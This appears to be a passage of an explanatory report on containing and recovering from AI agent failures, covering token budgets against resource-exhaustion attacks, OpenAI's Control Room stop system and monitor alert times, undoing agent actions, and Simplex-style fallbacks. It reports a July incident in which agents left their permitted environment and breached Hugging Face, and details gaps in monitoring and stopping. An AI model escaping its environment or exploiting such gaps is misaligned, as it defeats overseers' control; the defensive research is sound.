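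3. The Host gives the step one token budget. Retrying, restarting or renaming the agent doesn't produce another.
4. Before each model call, a gateway reserves the most that the call could cost. Afterwards it charges the actual cost and returns the rest.
5. If the budget runs out or the gateway detects a loop, the Host freezes the step. It may then try to finish the step with tokens from a recovery pool, which serves the whole run and never refills.

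To set the budget, the researchers first recorded how many tokens similar steps needed when nobody was attacking. Reservations make this more than the number of tokens spent. Suppose a step makes three calls that use 2,000, 3,000 and 4,000 tokens, and the third could have used up to 8,000. The step spends 9,000 tokens in total, but before the third call it needs 5,000 for the calls already made plus 8,000 in reserve, or 13,000. From many such figures they estimate a high but normal demand, Ŷ. The budget for a step is then

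B = (1 + ε) × max(Ŷ, q₁), rounded up,

where q₁ is the most the first call could cost and ε is a safety margin. With Ŷ = 13,000, a smaller q₁ and a margin of 10%, the step gets 14,300 tokens.

The estimate can be wrong and has no statistical guarantee. But however often the run fails, it can't use more than H tokens, its overall cap, because the recovery pool is a fixed part of that cap. This limit is guaranteed only if the Host and gateway remain uncompromised and the model's provider enforces the maximum length of each answer.

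Chen and colleagues tested the design on τ²-bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks in areas such as airlines, shops and telecoms. The comparison agent had the same task steps but lacked budgets, verified progress and recovery. Without an attack, the two performed about equally. On Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash, both completed 76% of tasks, and the design used 0.2% more tokens. On DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the design completed 86% of tasks, compared with 83% for the comparison agent, and used 1.4% fewer tokens.

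These are the Qwen results at the highest strength of each attack:

| Attack | Tokens per task, comparison agent | Tokens per task, Bounded Autonomy | Change in task success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to four planted texts of 128 KiB that stay in the context | 274,700 | 212,800 | −14 points |
| One oversized tool result of 512 KiB | 912,800 | about 211,000 | −3 points |
| Four false timeout errors | 218,300 | 207,200 | +5 points |

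Without an attack, both agents used about 180,000 tokens per task, so the design contained nearly all the extra token use caused by the oversized result. It made little difference with the false errors, which hadn't added many tokens. It cut token use by 22.5% against the planted texts, but task success fell to 43%, compared with 57% for the agent without the design.

As with a monitor that fails closed, an attacker who can exhaust a budget can stop the work. The recovery pool raised task success, averaged over all strengths of each attack, from 21%, 23% and 31% to 58%, 64% and 55%, in the order of the table. The runs used less than 40% of the pool for each type of attack, so the pool was seldom the limiting factor. In the false-error attack, 41% of the steps that entered recovery still failed.

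The team tested its own design and reported no comparison with a flat token cap per task, an obvious baseline, so it isn't clear how much the more complicated budgeting adds. The tests used attacks of fixed strength, and no attacker adjusted them to stay just under the limits. The method suits routine work, where designers can list the steps in advance and check each one in a database, but it would be hard to apply to open-ended research. H limits only a single run, so containing an attacker who can start thousands of runs requires a separate limit on the whole account.

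### How quickly can someone stop a run?

Stopping a run also contains a failure, but only from the moment the stop takes effect. If an agent takes r harmful actions per minute, the number it completes first is about

r × (t₁ + t₂ + t₃),

where t₁ is the time to detect the problem, t₂ the time to decide on a stop and t₃ the time for the stop to take effect.

OpenAI built a system to shorten t₃ across its research computers and announced it on 9 November 2026. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the system halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. Some descriptions make this sound like the best case, but it is the maximum. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, explains how it works:

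1. When a researcher starts a job, the job gets an identifier from Control Room.
2. The job sends this identifier with every request for model output.
3. The inference engine, the software that runs the model, asks Control Room whether the job may continue.
4. If a monitor or a person has ordered a stop, the engine refuses the request, and the job gets no more output from any model.

The delay occurs because the system caches recent permissions for a short time to handle the volume of requests, so a job can continue on an old permission after the order arrives. OpenAI is trying to reduce the delay to zero.

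OpenAI put the check in the inference engine because many teams write and often change experiment code, while nearly all model output passes through a few central programs, so a bug in an experiment can't disable the stop. Diario TI's *OpenAI ya puede cortar en 35 segundos cualquier experimento con sus modelos* adds that OpenAI continually searches for engines running without the check. This is the complete mediation that a reference monitor needs, applied to the model's output instead of its tool calls.

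The other two times can be much longer. In a September incident that Diario TI describes, OpenAI's monitor raised an alert after 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. The run continued for about two and a half hours after that. An agent sending ten messages a minute would have sent about 150 before the alert and another 1,500 or so before the stop. A 35-second delay adds about six. Control Room would have helped in such a case only if a person or program had ordered the stop sooner.

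Under OpenAI's targets, up to an hour can pass between its monitoring system flagging one of the most serious concerns and anyone ordering a stop. In August the company said it aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system flagging a concern. For the most serious alerts, staff then have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm, and otherwise they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI estimated that monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as generating the model output being checked.

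Whether an hour is soon enough depends on how fast the harm develops. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that OpenAI replayed the activity from the July incident through its newer monitors, which raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents left their permitted environment and more than 30 hours before the agents breached Hugging Face. An hour's delay would have left plenty of time to prevent that breach, but it would be too long to stop a fraudulent bank transfer, which takes seconds. OpenAI also already knew what had happened in the July incident when it ran this test.

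In serious cases, a monitor can also trigger a stop itself, which removes most of t₂. A false alarm then halts legitimate work before anyone has checked the alarm. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* reports that OpenAI has published no figures on false alarms or how often it has used Control Room, and no independent tests of the system's speed.

Control Room is also a shared service, so its failure affects every job that depends on it. OpenAI made it fail closed, and an outage in a research laboratory therefore wastes some computing time. A hospital or power company might be unable to accept the same rule for its essential services.

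Refusing further output doesn't necessarily end the job. CIOL points out that the job's own process may keep running without the model. If the agent has already started a program that copies files, for example, that program may finish without any further output from the model. To contain the failure, an operator also has to end those processes, revoke the agent's credentials and close its network connections. These steps don't recall messages or payments that have already been sent.

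## Can an agent's actions be undone?

Stopping an agent leaves its earlier actions in place, so somebody still has to reverse or repair them. *Safe to Resume?* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2026 survey of businesses in which 79% of respondents had reversed an agent's action and 42% reported losing revenue because of agent failures.

Whether a repair is possible depends on what the agent changed. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) separates the agent's own state from the state of the world. The agent's own state is its context, which the harness can always restore to an earlier point by deleting everything after it. If the bill-paying agent misreads an invoice at step 12, the harness can cut the context back to step 11, and the model no longer sees the mistake. The world is everything outside the context, such as files, bank accounts and other people's inboxes. If the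 agent made a payment at step 13, cutting back the context doesn't return the money.

Even the agent's own state is harder to restore if the agent has a long-term memory. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Always-On Agents*, point out that information from a deleted record can survive in whatever the agent derived from it. For example, if the agent has already copied a wrong account number into a summary of the supplier's details, deleting the original entry won't correct the summary.

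### Four classes of action

Zhai and colleagues sort actions by their effect on the world:

| Class | Meaning | Examples | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| No effect | The action changes nothing outside the agent | Reading a file, querying a database | Nothing to undo |
| Reversible | An exact inverse exists | Creating a file, setting a flag | Delete the file, unset the flag |
| Compensable | No exact inverse exists, but a further action makes the result acceptable | Sending an email with an error, booking a ticket | Send a correction, cancel for a fee |
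| Irreversible | No compensation exists, or it costs too much | Settling a payment, deleting the only copy of some data | Not possible |

They prove that once a compensable action conflicts with what the user wants, no algorithm can avoid the burden of compensating for it. If the action is irreversible, the agent can't fully satisfy the user at all. Both results follow almost directly from the definitions, but they matter in practice. A better model can't unsend an email, whereas a mail tool that holds each message for a minute makes many mistakes reversible. Designers can also arrange the work so that irreversible steps come last.

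Restarting a whole task throws away good work, and some of that loss is avoidable. When a user changes a request partway through a task, Zhai and colleagues roll the agent back only to just before the earliest compensable or irreversible action that conflicts with the new request. They tested this on simulated tasks of 12 to 15 steps, such as planning an event. In 1,008 runs with the model DeepSeek-V3, the results were about as good as after a full restart, which discarded 14.6 times as many completed steps.

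### Why nobody can recall a secret

The class of an action also depends on the circumstances. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set three conditions for restoring an earlier state exactly:

- Somebody has a complete record of that state.
- The agent or its user already has the authority to write it back.
- No outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

A disclosure fails the third condition. Suppose an agent emails a customer list to the wrong address and then deletes the message from the server. The recipient may already have read or copied the list, and restoring a backup wouldn't change that. Unlike a person's medical history, a leaked password can be replaced so that the old one stops working, but this doesn't reverse anything a stranger did with it in the meantime.

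Waghmare and Sufi therefore put any intended delivery of content to outsiders in the most severe of their five classes, even if the sender can delete the message. They labelled 536 tools that agents can use through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools. They put 115 of the 203 tools that can change something in the most severe class. The labels are AI-assisted drafts. When Sufi rated a sample of 148 tools, mostly by approving an AI's suggestions, only 75 ratings matched the draft, and 67 were more severe. The count is rough, but it suggests that many tools agents already use can do things that nobody can undo.

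Restoring an earlier state can destroy somebody else's work. In one experiment, an agent edited a file and another writer then changed a different paragraph. Restoring the saved copy removed both edits. A three-way merge, which compares the original, the agent's version and the current file, removed only the agent's edit. When the two edits overlapped, the merge left the conflict unresolved. In a database, deleting a table that the agent had created also deleted a row added later. These were small tests on artificial files, but they show that a recovery plan has to specify which later changes to keep.

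### Asking before an irreversible action

If an action can't be undone, the harness can ask for approval first. Waghmare and Sufi's software asks for approval before any action it doesn't classify as harmless or exactly restorable. Once the agent has read any data, the software also treats every call that could send data out as irreversible, unless the destination is on an approved list.

They replayed 2,158 recorded runs from AgentDojo and τ²-bench, all with one older model. In 29 of them, an attack had succeeded and they could link it to a particular action. Their software would have asked for approval before that action in all 29, while a simpler rule that distinguishes only reading from writing would have asked in 18. The software would have asked in the other 11 because it treats web requests as a possible way to leak data. Across 1,209 harmless runs, the two methods needed almost the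 same number of approvals (1,904 and 1,895), about 1.6 per run. A replay can't show whether people would have rejected the harmful actions.

*POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that blocks an action if it can't find an adequate way to undo it. A person first lists how each tool's effects can be reversed and gives each reversal a score between 0 and 1. A sequence of undo steps gets the score of its lowest-scoring step, and the program blocks the action if that score is below 0.80. On τ²-bench, agents scored higher with this check in only eight of 18 combinations of model and task type. Stronger models often did worse with it. The check blocks irreversible changes even when a customer wants them.

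### Preparing for recovery

Four older techniques help a system recover after a crash or a mistake.

A *checkpoint* is a saved copy of some state. Wu and colleagues examined 12 systems that save checkpoints for agents and found three main kinds of checkpoint. LangGraph and CrewAI, two frameworks for building agents, save the conversation and the progress of the task. Hermes and Cline save the project's files. E2B saves a whole virtual computer, including its memory and running programs. None of them can restore a bank account or somebody else's inbox.

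A *write-ahead log* records what a program is about to do before the program does it. Suppose the bill-paying agent crashes and the log contains "pay invoice 881" with no result after it. The crash may have come just before or just after the payment, so the harness has to check with the bank whether the payment went through.

Wu and colleagues showed that reordering the steps doesn't close this gap. They built 96 workflows that made payments, sent messages or changed resources, and interrupted each one between the action and the record of its completion. Recovery went wrong in 90 workflows when the agent acted first, typically by repeating the action, and in 93 when it recorded completion first, typically by skipping an action that had never happened. They chose the worst moment to interrupt, so these numbers don't measure how often recovery would go wrong in normal use.

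An *idempotent* operation has the same effect whether a program runs it once or several times. (Zhai and colleagues use the word more narrowly, for actions that change nothing.) An ordinary payment isn't idempotent, but the caller can attach a unique key to it. If the bank receives a second request with the same key, it returns the first result without paying again. If a crash leaves it unclear whether the payment went through, the harness can retry with the same key.

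A *staged commit* prepares changes where nobody can act on them yet, checks them and then releases them. Tether does this when it runs a command in a disposable copy of the file system. Several services can do this together with a *two-phase commit*. Each service first reserves what it needs and guarantees that it will complete its part, and a coordinator then signals them all to proceed. *SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) notes that this gives stronger guarantees but takes more coordination and can leave services waiting. It also works only if every service supports it.

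### A trip that fails at the third booking

Many services let a client only book and cancel. A long task that uses such services can be run as a *saga*, which Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed in 1987. A saga divides the task into steps T₁, …, Tₙ, each of which takes effect at once, and pairs each step Tᵢ with a compensation Cᵢ, such as a cancellation. If step Tⱼ fails, the system runs the compensations for the completed steps in reverse order, Cⱼ₋₁, …, C₁.

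Chang and Geng give the example of a traveller who wants to visit Berlin and Cologne from San Francisco. The agent has to make five bookings: the flight to Berlin, a hotel there, the train to Cologne, a hotel there and the flight home. Suppose the train is sold out. With invented prices, the saga runs like this:

| Order | Action | Result | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | T₁: book the flight to Berlin | Succeeds | $900 paid |
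| 2 | T₂: book the Berlin hotel | Succeeds | $480 paid |
| 3 | T₃: book the train to Cologne | Fails | Nothing paid |
| 4 | C₂: cancel the Berlin hotel | Succeeds | $420 refunded |
| 5 | C₁: cancel the flight to Berlin | Succeeds | $750 refunded |

The traveller has paid $1,380 and received $1,170 back, so the failed trip costs $210. The agent never made the last two bookings, so it doesn't have to cancel them.

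The reverse order matters because later bookings depend on earlier ones. If the system crashes after cancelling the hotel, the traveller still has a flight and can book another room, whereas cancelling the flight first might have left them with a hotel room and no way to get there. A cancellation can also fail, if the hotel's website is down, for example, so the system has to keep retrying it. The cancellation therefore needs to be idempotent, meaning that repeating it has no further effect.

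Cancelling everything may be the wrong response, since a $45 coach ticket to Cologne would have saved the trip. A designer can have the system look for a substitute before it starts compensating. Making the bookings that are cheapest to cancel first would also limit the loss, but here the hotel dates depend on which flight is available.

### SagaLLM

SagaLLM applies this pattern to groups of language-model agents. It saves three kinds of state outside the models' contexts:

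- **Application state** holds the data of the task itself, such as the bookings.
- **Operation state** holds each step's inputs, outputs, status and reasoning, along with the action that would compensate for it.
- **Dependency state** records which steps rely on which others, and under what conditions.

Recovery starts when a step fails or its output doesn't pass validation, for instance because a fare exceeds the budget. The system then uses the dependencies to work out which steps to compensate for. Some of the validators are language models, so they can miss a problem or raise a false alarm. Kang and colleagues add that a language model generates the logic that produces the compensating actions.

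Chang and Geng tested SagaLLM in March 2025 on four planning problems, alongside four models working alone. In one, a family must plan airport pickups and cooking for a 6 p.m. Thanksgiving dinner, and then one guest's plane arrives three hours late. Claude 3.7's revised plan left the oven unattended, allowed 30 minutes for an hour's drive, cut the time for the side dishes and moved dinner to 6:30, all contrary to the instructions. SagaLLM stored each person's situation and the constraints externally. When the delay came, it returned to the last saved state and combined the old constraints with the new one before planning again.

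Chang and Geng report that SagaLLM produced more consistent plans and followed constraints better than the models alone. The dinner problem mainly tests whether a system keeps track of its constraints, because cancelling an entry in a schedule has no consequences. Later models may also need less help keeping track of constraints.

Kang and colleagues, a rival team, later built a simplified version of SagaLLM's list of compensating actions and tested it on τ²-bench. The list raised the average score in seven of the 18 combinations of model and type of task, mostly for weaker models on airline tasks. The two models that scored highest on airline tasks without the list scored lower with it on all three types of task. These scores measure completed tasks rather than prevented harm.

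### STRATUS

STRATUS is a system of agents that repairs failures in cloud services. According to Kang and colleagues, it treats each attempted repair as a transaction with a limited number of actions. It saves a checkpoint and keeps a stack of the actions it has carried out. It decides whether to keep the repair based on a single number that measures how severe the failure is. If it rejects the repair, an "undo agent" reverses the actions on the stack. The designers call this rule transactional non-regression.

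Suppose STRATUS is trying to repair a website with four failing services. It restarts one program, changes a memory limit and redirects some traffic, after which seven services are failing. Its undo agent would reverse these actions from last to first, starting with the traffic route, before STRATUS tried something else. STRATUS can therefore experiment without making the failure steadily worse.

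This rule suits cloud repairs because the operator controls most of what the agent changes and can measure the result quickly. It would be weaker for an office assistant, since no simple number shows that an email has offended a customer. It also can't undo some actions, such as deleting data without a backup. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a review of research on cloud reliability, lists STRATUS's form of rollback among five recommended practices. It notes that the evidence for these practices comes mainly from software repositories and test environments, with little from agents in production.

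### AgentRewind

*AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lets the agent decide when to return to an earlier state. Each time the model is about to make a decision, the software saves the agent's context and workspace files together. If the agent concludes that it is stuck, it picks an earlier checkpoint from a list and writes a note about what it has learned. The software restores the files and context and adds the note, and the agent continues.

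To test it, they built MettleBench, a benchmark of 82 engineering tasks, each with five to 12 requirements. When the agent submits its work, a fixed program describes the first requirement that the work doesn't meet. A run fails if the agent gets stuck on the same requirement five times in a row. With GPT-5.4, the agent completed 62.2% of tasks when it could only continue forwards and 87.8% when it could rewind.

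In one task, the agent had to repair a software library and catalogue its test files without changing six deliberately broken ones. It ran the catalogue program with the wrong setting, which overwrote the broken files. An agent that could only continue forwards never recovered their exact contents. An agent that restarted from the beginning got the files back but lost its repairs to the library. AgentRewind returned to the moment just before the mistake, which restored the files and kept the repairs. It then used the right setting.

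The researchers also removed parts of the design one at a time:

| Version | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| No rewinding | 62.2% |
| Full AgentRewind | 87.8% |
| Restores the context but not the files | 43.9% |
| Restores the files but not the context | 65.9% |
| Restores both but adds no note | 51.2% |

Restoring only the agent's context did worse than not rewinding. The restored agent has no record of changes that are still in its files, so it may plan as if those changes never happened.

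In another test, the agent got a second chance at 50 failed runs, starting from exactly the same point. It finished 30% of the tasks with rewinding and 8% without. This measures recovery directly, and it also shows that most of the runs still failed even with rewinding.

The large gain on MettleBench may partly reflect how the team built it, because many of its tasks involve ordinary operations that the agent's tools can't undo. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, which other researchers created, rewinding raised the share of completed tasks only from 78.7% to 83.1%. AgentRewind also depends on outside feedback to show that something is wrong, and it restores only workspace files, so it can't take back a network request the agent has already sent.

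### When restoring a checkpoint causes harm

A complete and correct checkpoint can still be unsafe to resume from, because the rest of the world has changed since it was saved. Wu and colleagues identified five ways this can happen. They ran 347 benchmark tasks in each of five frameworks and restored one randomly chosen checkpoint from each of the 1,735 runs.

| Failure | Example | Share of runs |
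|---|---|---|
| The checkpoint leaves out something the agent needs | The agent remembers that it validated a file, but the file has reverted to an older version | 67.2% |
| The saved parts come from different moments | The conversation says the tests passed, but the code is from before the repair | 28.2% |
| The outside world has changed | A restored mailing list includes somebody who has since left the company | 11.4% |
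| Repeating a step gives a different result | A random test finds a defect, the agent crashes before recording it, and the second test misses it | 67.7% |
| The agent forgets an outside effect | The agent creates an access key, crashes and creates another, while the first stays active | 2.3% |

The researchers counted any mismatch in information that could change the task's outcome. Many such mismatches would be harmless in practice, so the high percentages don't mean that two-thirds of restores do damage. The last failure was rare mainly because few benchmark tasks used outside services. An agent that pays bills would probably run into it more often.

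The results also depended on what each framework saves. Hermes and Cline can restore files and conversation to different moments, and did so in about 70% of their runs. The other three never did. E2B, which saves the whole virtual computer, avoided the first two failures but still had the others. Saving more therefore helps with the agent's own state but not with the outside world.

Some of these problems are simple to fix. Wu and colleagues found 1,357 vague references in the saved states, most often the word "now", which means a different time after a restore. Saving the actual date and time avoids the confusion.

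### Repeated payments and revived permissions

Idempotency keys are meant to prevent double payments, but they can fail if the model writes the key. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that sends $500 to Bob with a unique reference number. The agent crashes before saving any record of the transfer, and the framework restores a checkpoint from before the payment. The model then writes the request again with a new reference number, so the bank treats it as a new payment and Bob receives $1,000 in total. In the paper's tests with a simulated bank, all ten restores led to a duplicate payment, compared with none in ten runs without a restore.

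Restoring an agent from a checkpoint can also bring back a permission it has already used. Suppose a manager gives a single-use approval to delete one customer's data. The agent deletes the data, and somebody then restores a checkpoint from just before the deletion. The restored agent has the approval in its context but no memory of using it. A server that checks only whether the approval is genuine may accept it for a different customer. In the tests, such a server accepted the old approval both times, while a server that kept a list of used approvals rejected it every time.

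To prevent both problems, Zheng and colleagues propose ACRFence, a program between the agent and its tools that logs every irreversible call. The log stays in place when the agent goes back to a checkpoint. After a restore, ACRFence compares each new call with the log:

1. If the new call has the same purpose as a logged one, ACRFence returns the recorded response without running the call again. This is a *replay*.
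2. If the purpose differs, for example because the recipient has changed, ACRFence blocks the call until the agent explicitly starts a new branch of the task. This is a *fork*.
3. If the call would reuse a spent credential, ACRFence informs the agent before it tries.

ACRFence uses a small language model to decide whether two calls have the same purpose, so developers don't have to describe every tool by hand. Zheng and colleagues tested the hazards but not ACRFence itself, and they acknowledge that the model could misclassify a call or be deliberately deceived. For payments, the harness could build the key without a model by using the invoice number, which stays the same after a restore. The servers still have to keep their own lists of used keys and approvals.

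*Resume Means Resume* (2026) extends this idea with a machine-checked specification of how a framework should resume. It measures five frameworks against the specification and adds a repair to the part that saves checkpoints, using the same replay-or-fork approach.

### How much research covers recovery?

Ding and colleagues surveyed 435 works, mostly from 2023 to 2026, on agents that keep information between tasks. They found more research on storing and retrieving this information than on controlling, repairing or deleting it, and they call rollback the rarest capability.

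The survey doesn't measure what share of all agent research deals with recovery. It also covers work on memory, benchmarks and failures, and it calls itself a scoped map instead of a complete count, so it could omit a paper on reversing bank transfers. Still, the imbalance fits the evidence above, in which direct measurements of recovery mostly concern files and simulated services.

### Why repair time matters

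Faster repair can improve a service as much as preventing failures. *Availability* is the share of time that a service works:

availability = time between failures / (time between failures + repair time)

*The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026), a proposed design for running many agents, lists both of these times as evidence of availability. Suppose a service runs for 100 hours on average before it fails. If each repair takes five hours, its availability is 100/105, or 95.2%. If a tested checkpoint cuts the repair to 30 minutes, availability rises to 100/100.5, or 99.5%. This reduces downtime from about 417 hours a year to about 44. To get the same improvement without faster repairs, the designer would have to make failures ten times rarer.

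The availability formula counts only the hours when the service isn't working. It gives a lost hour of calendar access the same weight as an hour in which the agent deleted the only copy of a company's accounts. If an agent emails 40,000 customer records to a stranger and keeps working, its availability doesn't fall.

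## What should keep running when a part fails?

Some services can't stop even for a quick repair. Suppose a hospital uses an agent to assign operating rooms and staff, and the monitor that checks its tool calls crashes. If the harness then refuses every call, this prevents wrong bookings, but the agent also can't find a room for a patient with a ruptured appendix, and staff can't look up who is on duty. By the SEI's definition, the scheduler has failed its mission even though its data are intact.

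Degraded operation avoids this because the designer can decide for each function whether it should continue or refuse. The scheduler could keep showing the last confirmed rota, marked with the time of the last update, while refusing to change any booking and sending urgent requests to a coordinator. An old rota is inconvenient, but refusing changes prevents wrong bookings, which can leave a patient without a surgeon.

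A degraded mode shouldn't allow the agent to do anything the normal mode would block. Otherwise, an attacker who wants a forbidden booking can get it by crashing the monitor.

### The Simplex architecture

Aircraft engineers can't rely on halting, because a plane in flight has to keep flying. One of their solutions is the Simplex architecture, which was already about 20 years old when *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) described it. It has three parts:

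- **The advanced controller** performs well, but nobody has verified it. It may be a neural network.
- **The baseline controller** is simpler and usually performs worse, but engineers have proved that it keeps the system safe from a known set of starting points.
- **The switch**, also verified, decides which of the two is in control.

At every time step:

1. The advanced controller proposes a command.
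2. The switch works out where the system could be by the time it can next intervene.
3. If the baseline controller could still keep the system safe from all of those places, the switch passes the command on.
4. If not, the baseline controller takes over now.

The switch therefore has to act while the system is still safe. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls a state *admissible* if it satisfies every safety constraint. The *recoverable* states, R, are the admissible ones from which the baseline controller can keep the system in R from then on. If x is the current state and τ is the time before the switch can next take effect, the advanced controller may stay in control only if

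Reach(x, τ) ⊆ R,

where Reach(x, τ) is every state the system could get to within τ.

For a car approaching a stationary obstacle, the baseline controller can simply brake. Let d be the distance to the obstacle, v the speed, b the braking deceleration and A the hardest the advanced controller could accelerate. The car may speed up for the whole of τ before the brakes act, so the switch must hand over once d is no greater than

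D = vτ + ½Aτ² + (v + Aτ)² / 2b.

The first two terms give the distance covered before braking starts, and the last gives the braking distance from the higher speed. At 20 m/s (72 km/h), with τ = 0.5 s, A = 2 m/s² and b = 5 m/s²,

D = 10 + 0.25 + 44.1 = 54.35 m.

If the switch acts 40 metres from the obstacle, the car would hit it at about 12 m/s (43 km/h) in the worst case, even though braking from 20 m/s takes only 40 metres.

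The guarantee holds only if these numbers are right. On a wet road where b is 3 m/s², the car needs about 84 metres, so a switch set for dry roads would act too late. A designer could assume a wet road all year, but the car would then brake earlier than necessary on dry days. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) describes this as a general difficulty. Switching conditions that engineers compute in advance take little computation to check, but they can be overcautious. More exact checks have to run while the system is operating and may not finish in time.

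### Simplex in aircraft, robots and cars

Auto GCAS, which keeps fighter aircraft from flying into the ground, has a very simple baseline controller. According to *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021), the controller performs a predefined roll-and-pull manoeuvre. Engineers can study one manoeuvre thoroughly, and the controller doesn't need to complete the pilot's mission.

Sometimes the fallback needs to be more sophisticated than that, which makes it hard to verify in advance. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, proved that checks during operation can replace advance verification of the fallback controller. Such designs check a whole sequence of commands before using it, and keep an earlier safe sequence in reserve in case the check fails or runs out of time. In one case study, neural networks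 controlling groups of F-16 aircraft occasionally issued unsafe commands, but the architecture provably prevented collisions. The proof applies to a mathematical model of the aircraft, so whether it holds for real aircraft depends on how closely they match the model.

In cars, measuring d is also a problem. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) notes that a program that detects whether a car has left the conditions it was designed for may itself use machine learning, and so make errors. If the car can't identify an object 100 metres ahead, the report recommends that it hedge by slowing down and moving closer until it can. In the example above, slowing to 10 m/s cuts the required distance from about 54 metres to 17, and the car still gets its passengers to their destination, though later.

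### What carries over to language-model agents

Simplex needs a measurable safe region and a verified fallback that can take over in time, but a language-model agent often has neither. *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (2026) describes adapting such concepts to agents as an open question, because an agent's failures come from faulty reasoning and ignored protocols rather than broken hardware. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) adds that nobody can list an agent's possible failures at design time.

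That last point is less damaging than it looks, because Simplex doesn't require a list of the ways the advanced controller might fail. The switch depends only on where the system could end up. Describing the bad outcomes is harder, since a message upsetting a patient's family can't be written as an inequality the way a car hitting an obstacle can.

For narrow tasks, a designer can sometimes supply everything Simplex needs. Suppose a ward must have four nurses on each night shift, and a scheduling agent arranges swaps between them. If a swap falls through, a fixed program can call in one of two on-call nurses, who need two hours to arrive. The shift is recoverable if it has no more than two gaps and starts in at least two hours. The handover time can be calculated like a stopping distance, using hours instead of metres. If the harness checks every 30 minutes, it must hand over to the fixed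 program at the last check that is at least two hours before the shift, which may be up to two and a half hours before it.

Unlike an aircraft, an agent can often pause for a minute without harm. But a baseline controller can't undo some of an agent's actions, such as sending an email. For these actions, the switch has to act before the call runs, so it does the same job as a reference monitor.

Designers have so far adopted Simplex's separation of roles more readily than its formal guarantees. In *ADMITBench* (2026), a benchmark for industrial advice, a language model proposes an action and an independent evaluator decides whether it is eligible. The paper states that this design doesn't inherit Simplex's guarantees. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) proposes full Simplex, with a verified safe controller, for physical systems that contain such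 models, but only as a research agenda.

*Soteria* (2026) points out that existing monitors can block an agent's tool call but offer no verified plan for what to do instead. Its system makes a plan before the agent calls any tool and checks it against a formal specification. If the check fails, the planner gets a limited number of attempts to repair the plan. If no plan passes completely, the system uses the strongest partly verified one, whereas the last resort in Simplex is usually the part that engineers trust most. Soteria still enforces the specification while the agent works, so using a partly verified plan doesn't remove the other checks. In the paper's own tests, task success was 4.7 to 43.9 percentage points higher than with the best alternative, depending on the model and benchmark.

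### Fallbacks for an agent

Without a full Simplex design, the hospital still has several fallbacks to choose from:

| Fallback | What the scheduler still does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only mode | Shows the last confirmed rota | The rota gradually goes out of date |
| Fixed workflow | Fills gaps from the on-call list by a set rule | The rule can't handle unusual requests |
| Second model | Does most of its normal work | The second model may fail for the same reason |
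| Queued work | Accepts routine requests for later | Requests pile up, and some expire |
| Handover to a person | Passes urgent requests to a coordinator | People are slower and may lack the context |

A fixed workflow is the closest to a Simplex baseline, since engineers can test it fully and it runs without a model. There is some indirect evidence from financial markets that this arrangement survives an outage. Wu (2026), in *AIDA*, compared a register of AI outages with public records of automated trading on the Ethereum blockchain. On the day of an eight-hour outage, the number of accounts releasing new trading programs fell to about 67% of its usual level (95% confidence interval 49% to 92%). Arbitrage by existing programs stayed at 99% of its usual level during outage hours. Traders apparently need the models to write programs but not to run them. Wu couldn't observe who uses AI, so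 this explanation rests on the timing. A hospital could divide the work the same way, using a model to help draft the on-call rules and ordinary software to apply them.

The traditional last resort is to hand control to a person. Safety engineering usually relies on this, as with aircraft autopilots (Rueß, 2022, *Systems Challenges for Trustworthy Embodied Systems*). It works only if the person has enough time to react. In emergency braking, for example, no human can react quickly enough (Rueß and Burton, 2022, *Safe AI*).

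A scheduling problem leaves more time, but the people covering for the agent can still fall behind. Suppose the agent receives 60 requests an hour, and two clerks can each handle ten. During a four-hour outage, 160 requests pile up. If the restored agent can process 90 an hour while 60 new ones keep arriving, it takes more than five hours to clear the backlog. The clerks need a sorting rule agreed before the outage, so that urgent requests don't wait behind changes to next month's holidays. When the agent returns to the queue, it should check that each request is still needed, because some patients will have gone elsewhere.

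### How often do model providers fail?

Wu's register covers 17 companies that run their own models, from January 2025 to October 2026. It contains 709 disruptions that affected developers and lasted between one and 24 hours:

| Provider | Disruptions | Total hours | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 303 | 838 | 2.8 hours |
| OpenAI | 175 | 887 | 5.1 hours |
| Nine Chinese providers | 96 | 286 | 3.0 hours |
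| Six other providers | 135 | 575 | 4.3 hours |

Anthropic's and OpenAI's totals each come to a little over 5% of the period. Many disruptions affected only some models or raised the error rate for some users, so these totals don't measure how long either service was completely down. The register also depends heavily on what companies report, so an open company may look less reliable than a secretive one. Still, a hospital that relies on one provider should expect disruptions lasting several hours.

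If the two companies' disruptions were independent, they would overlap in about 0.3% of hours, or about 46 hours over the period. Shared causes would raise this figure. Companies stated a cause in only about 5% of their status reports, and 27% of the disruptions with a stated cause began with a cloud company the provider depended on.

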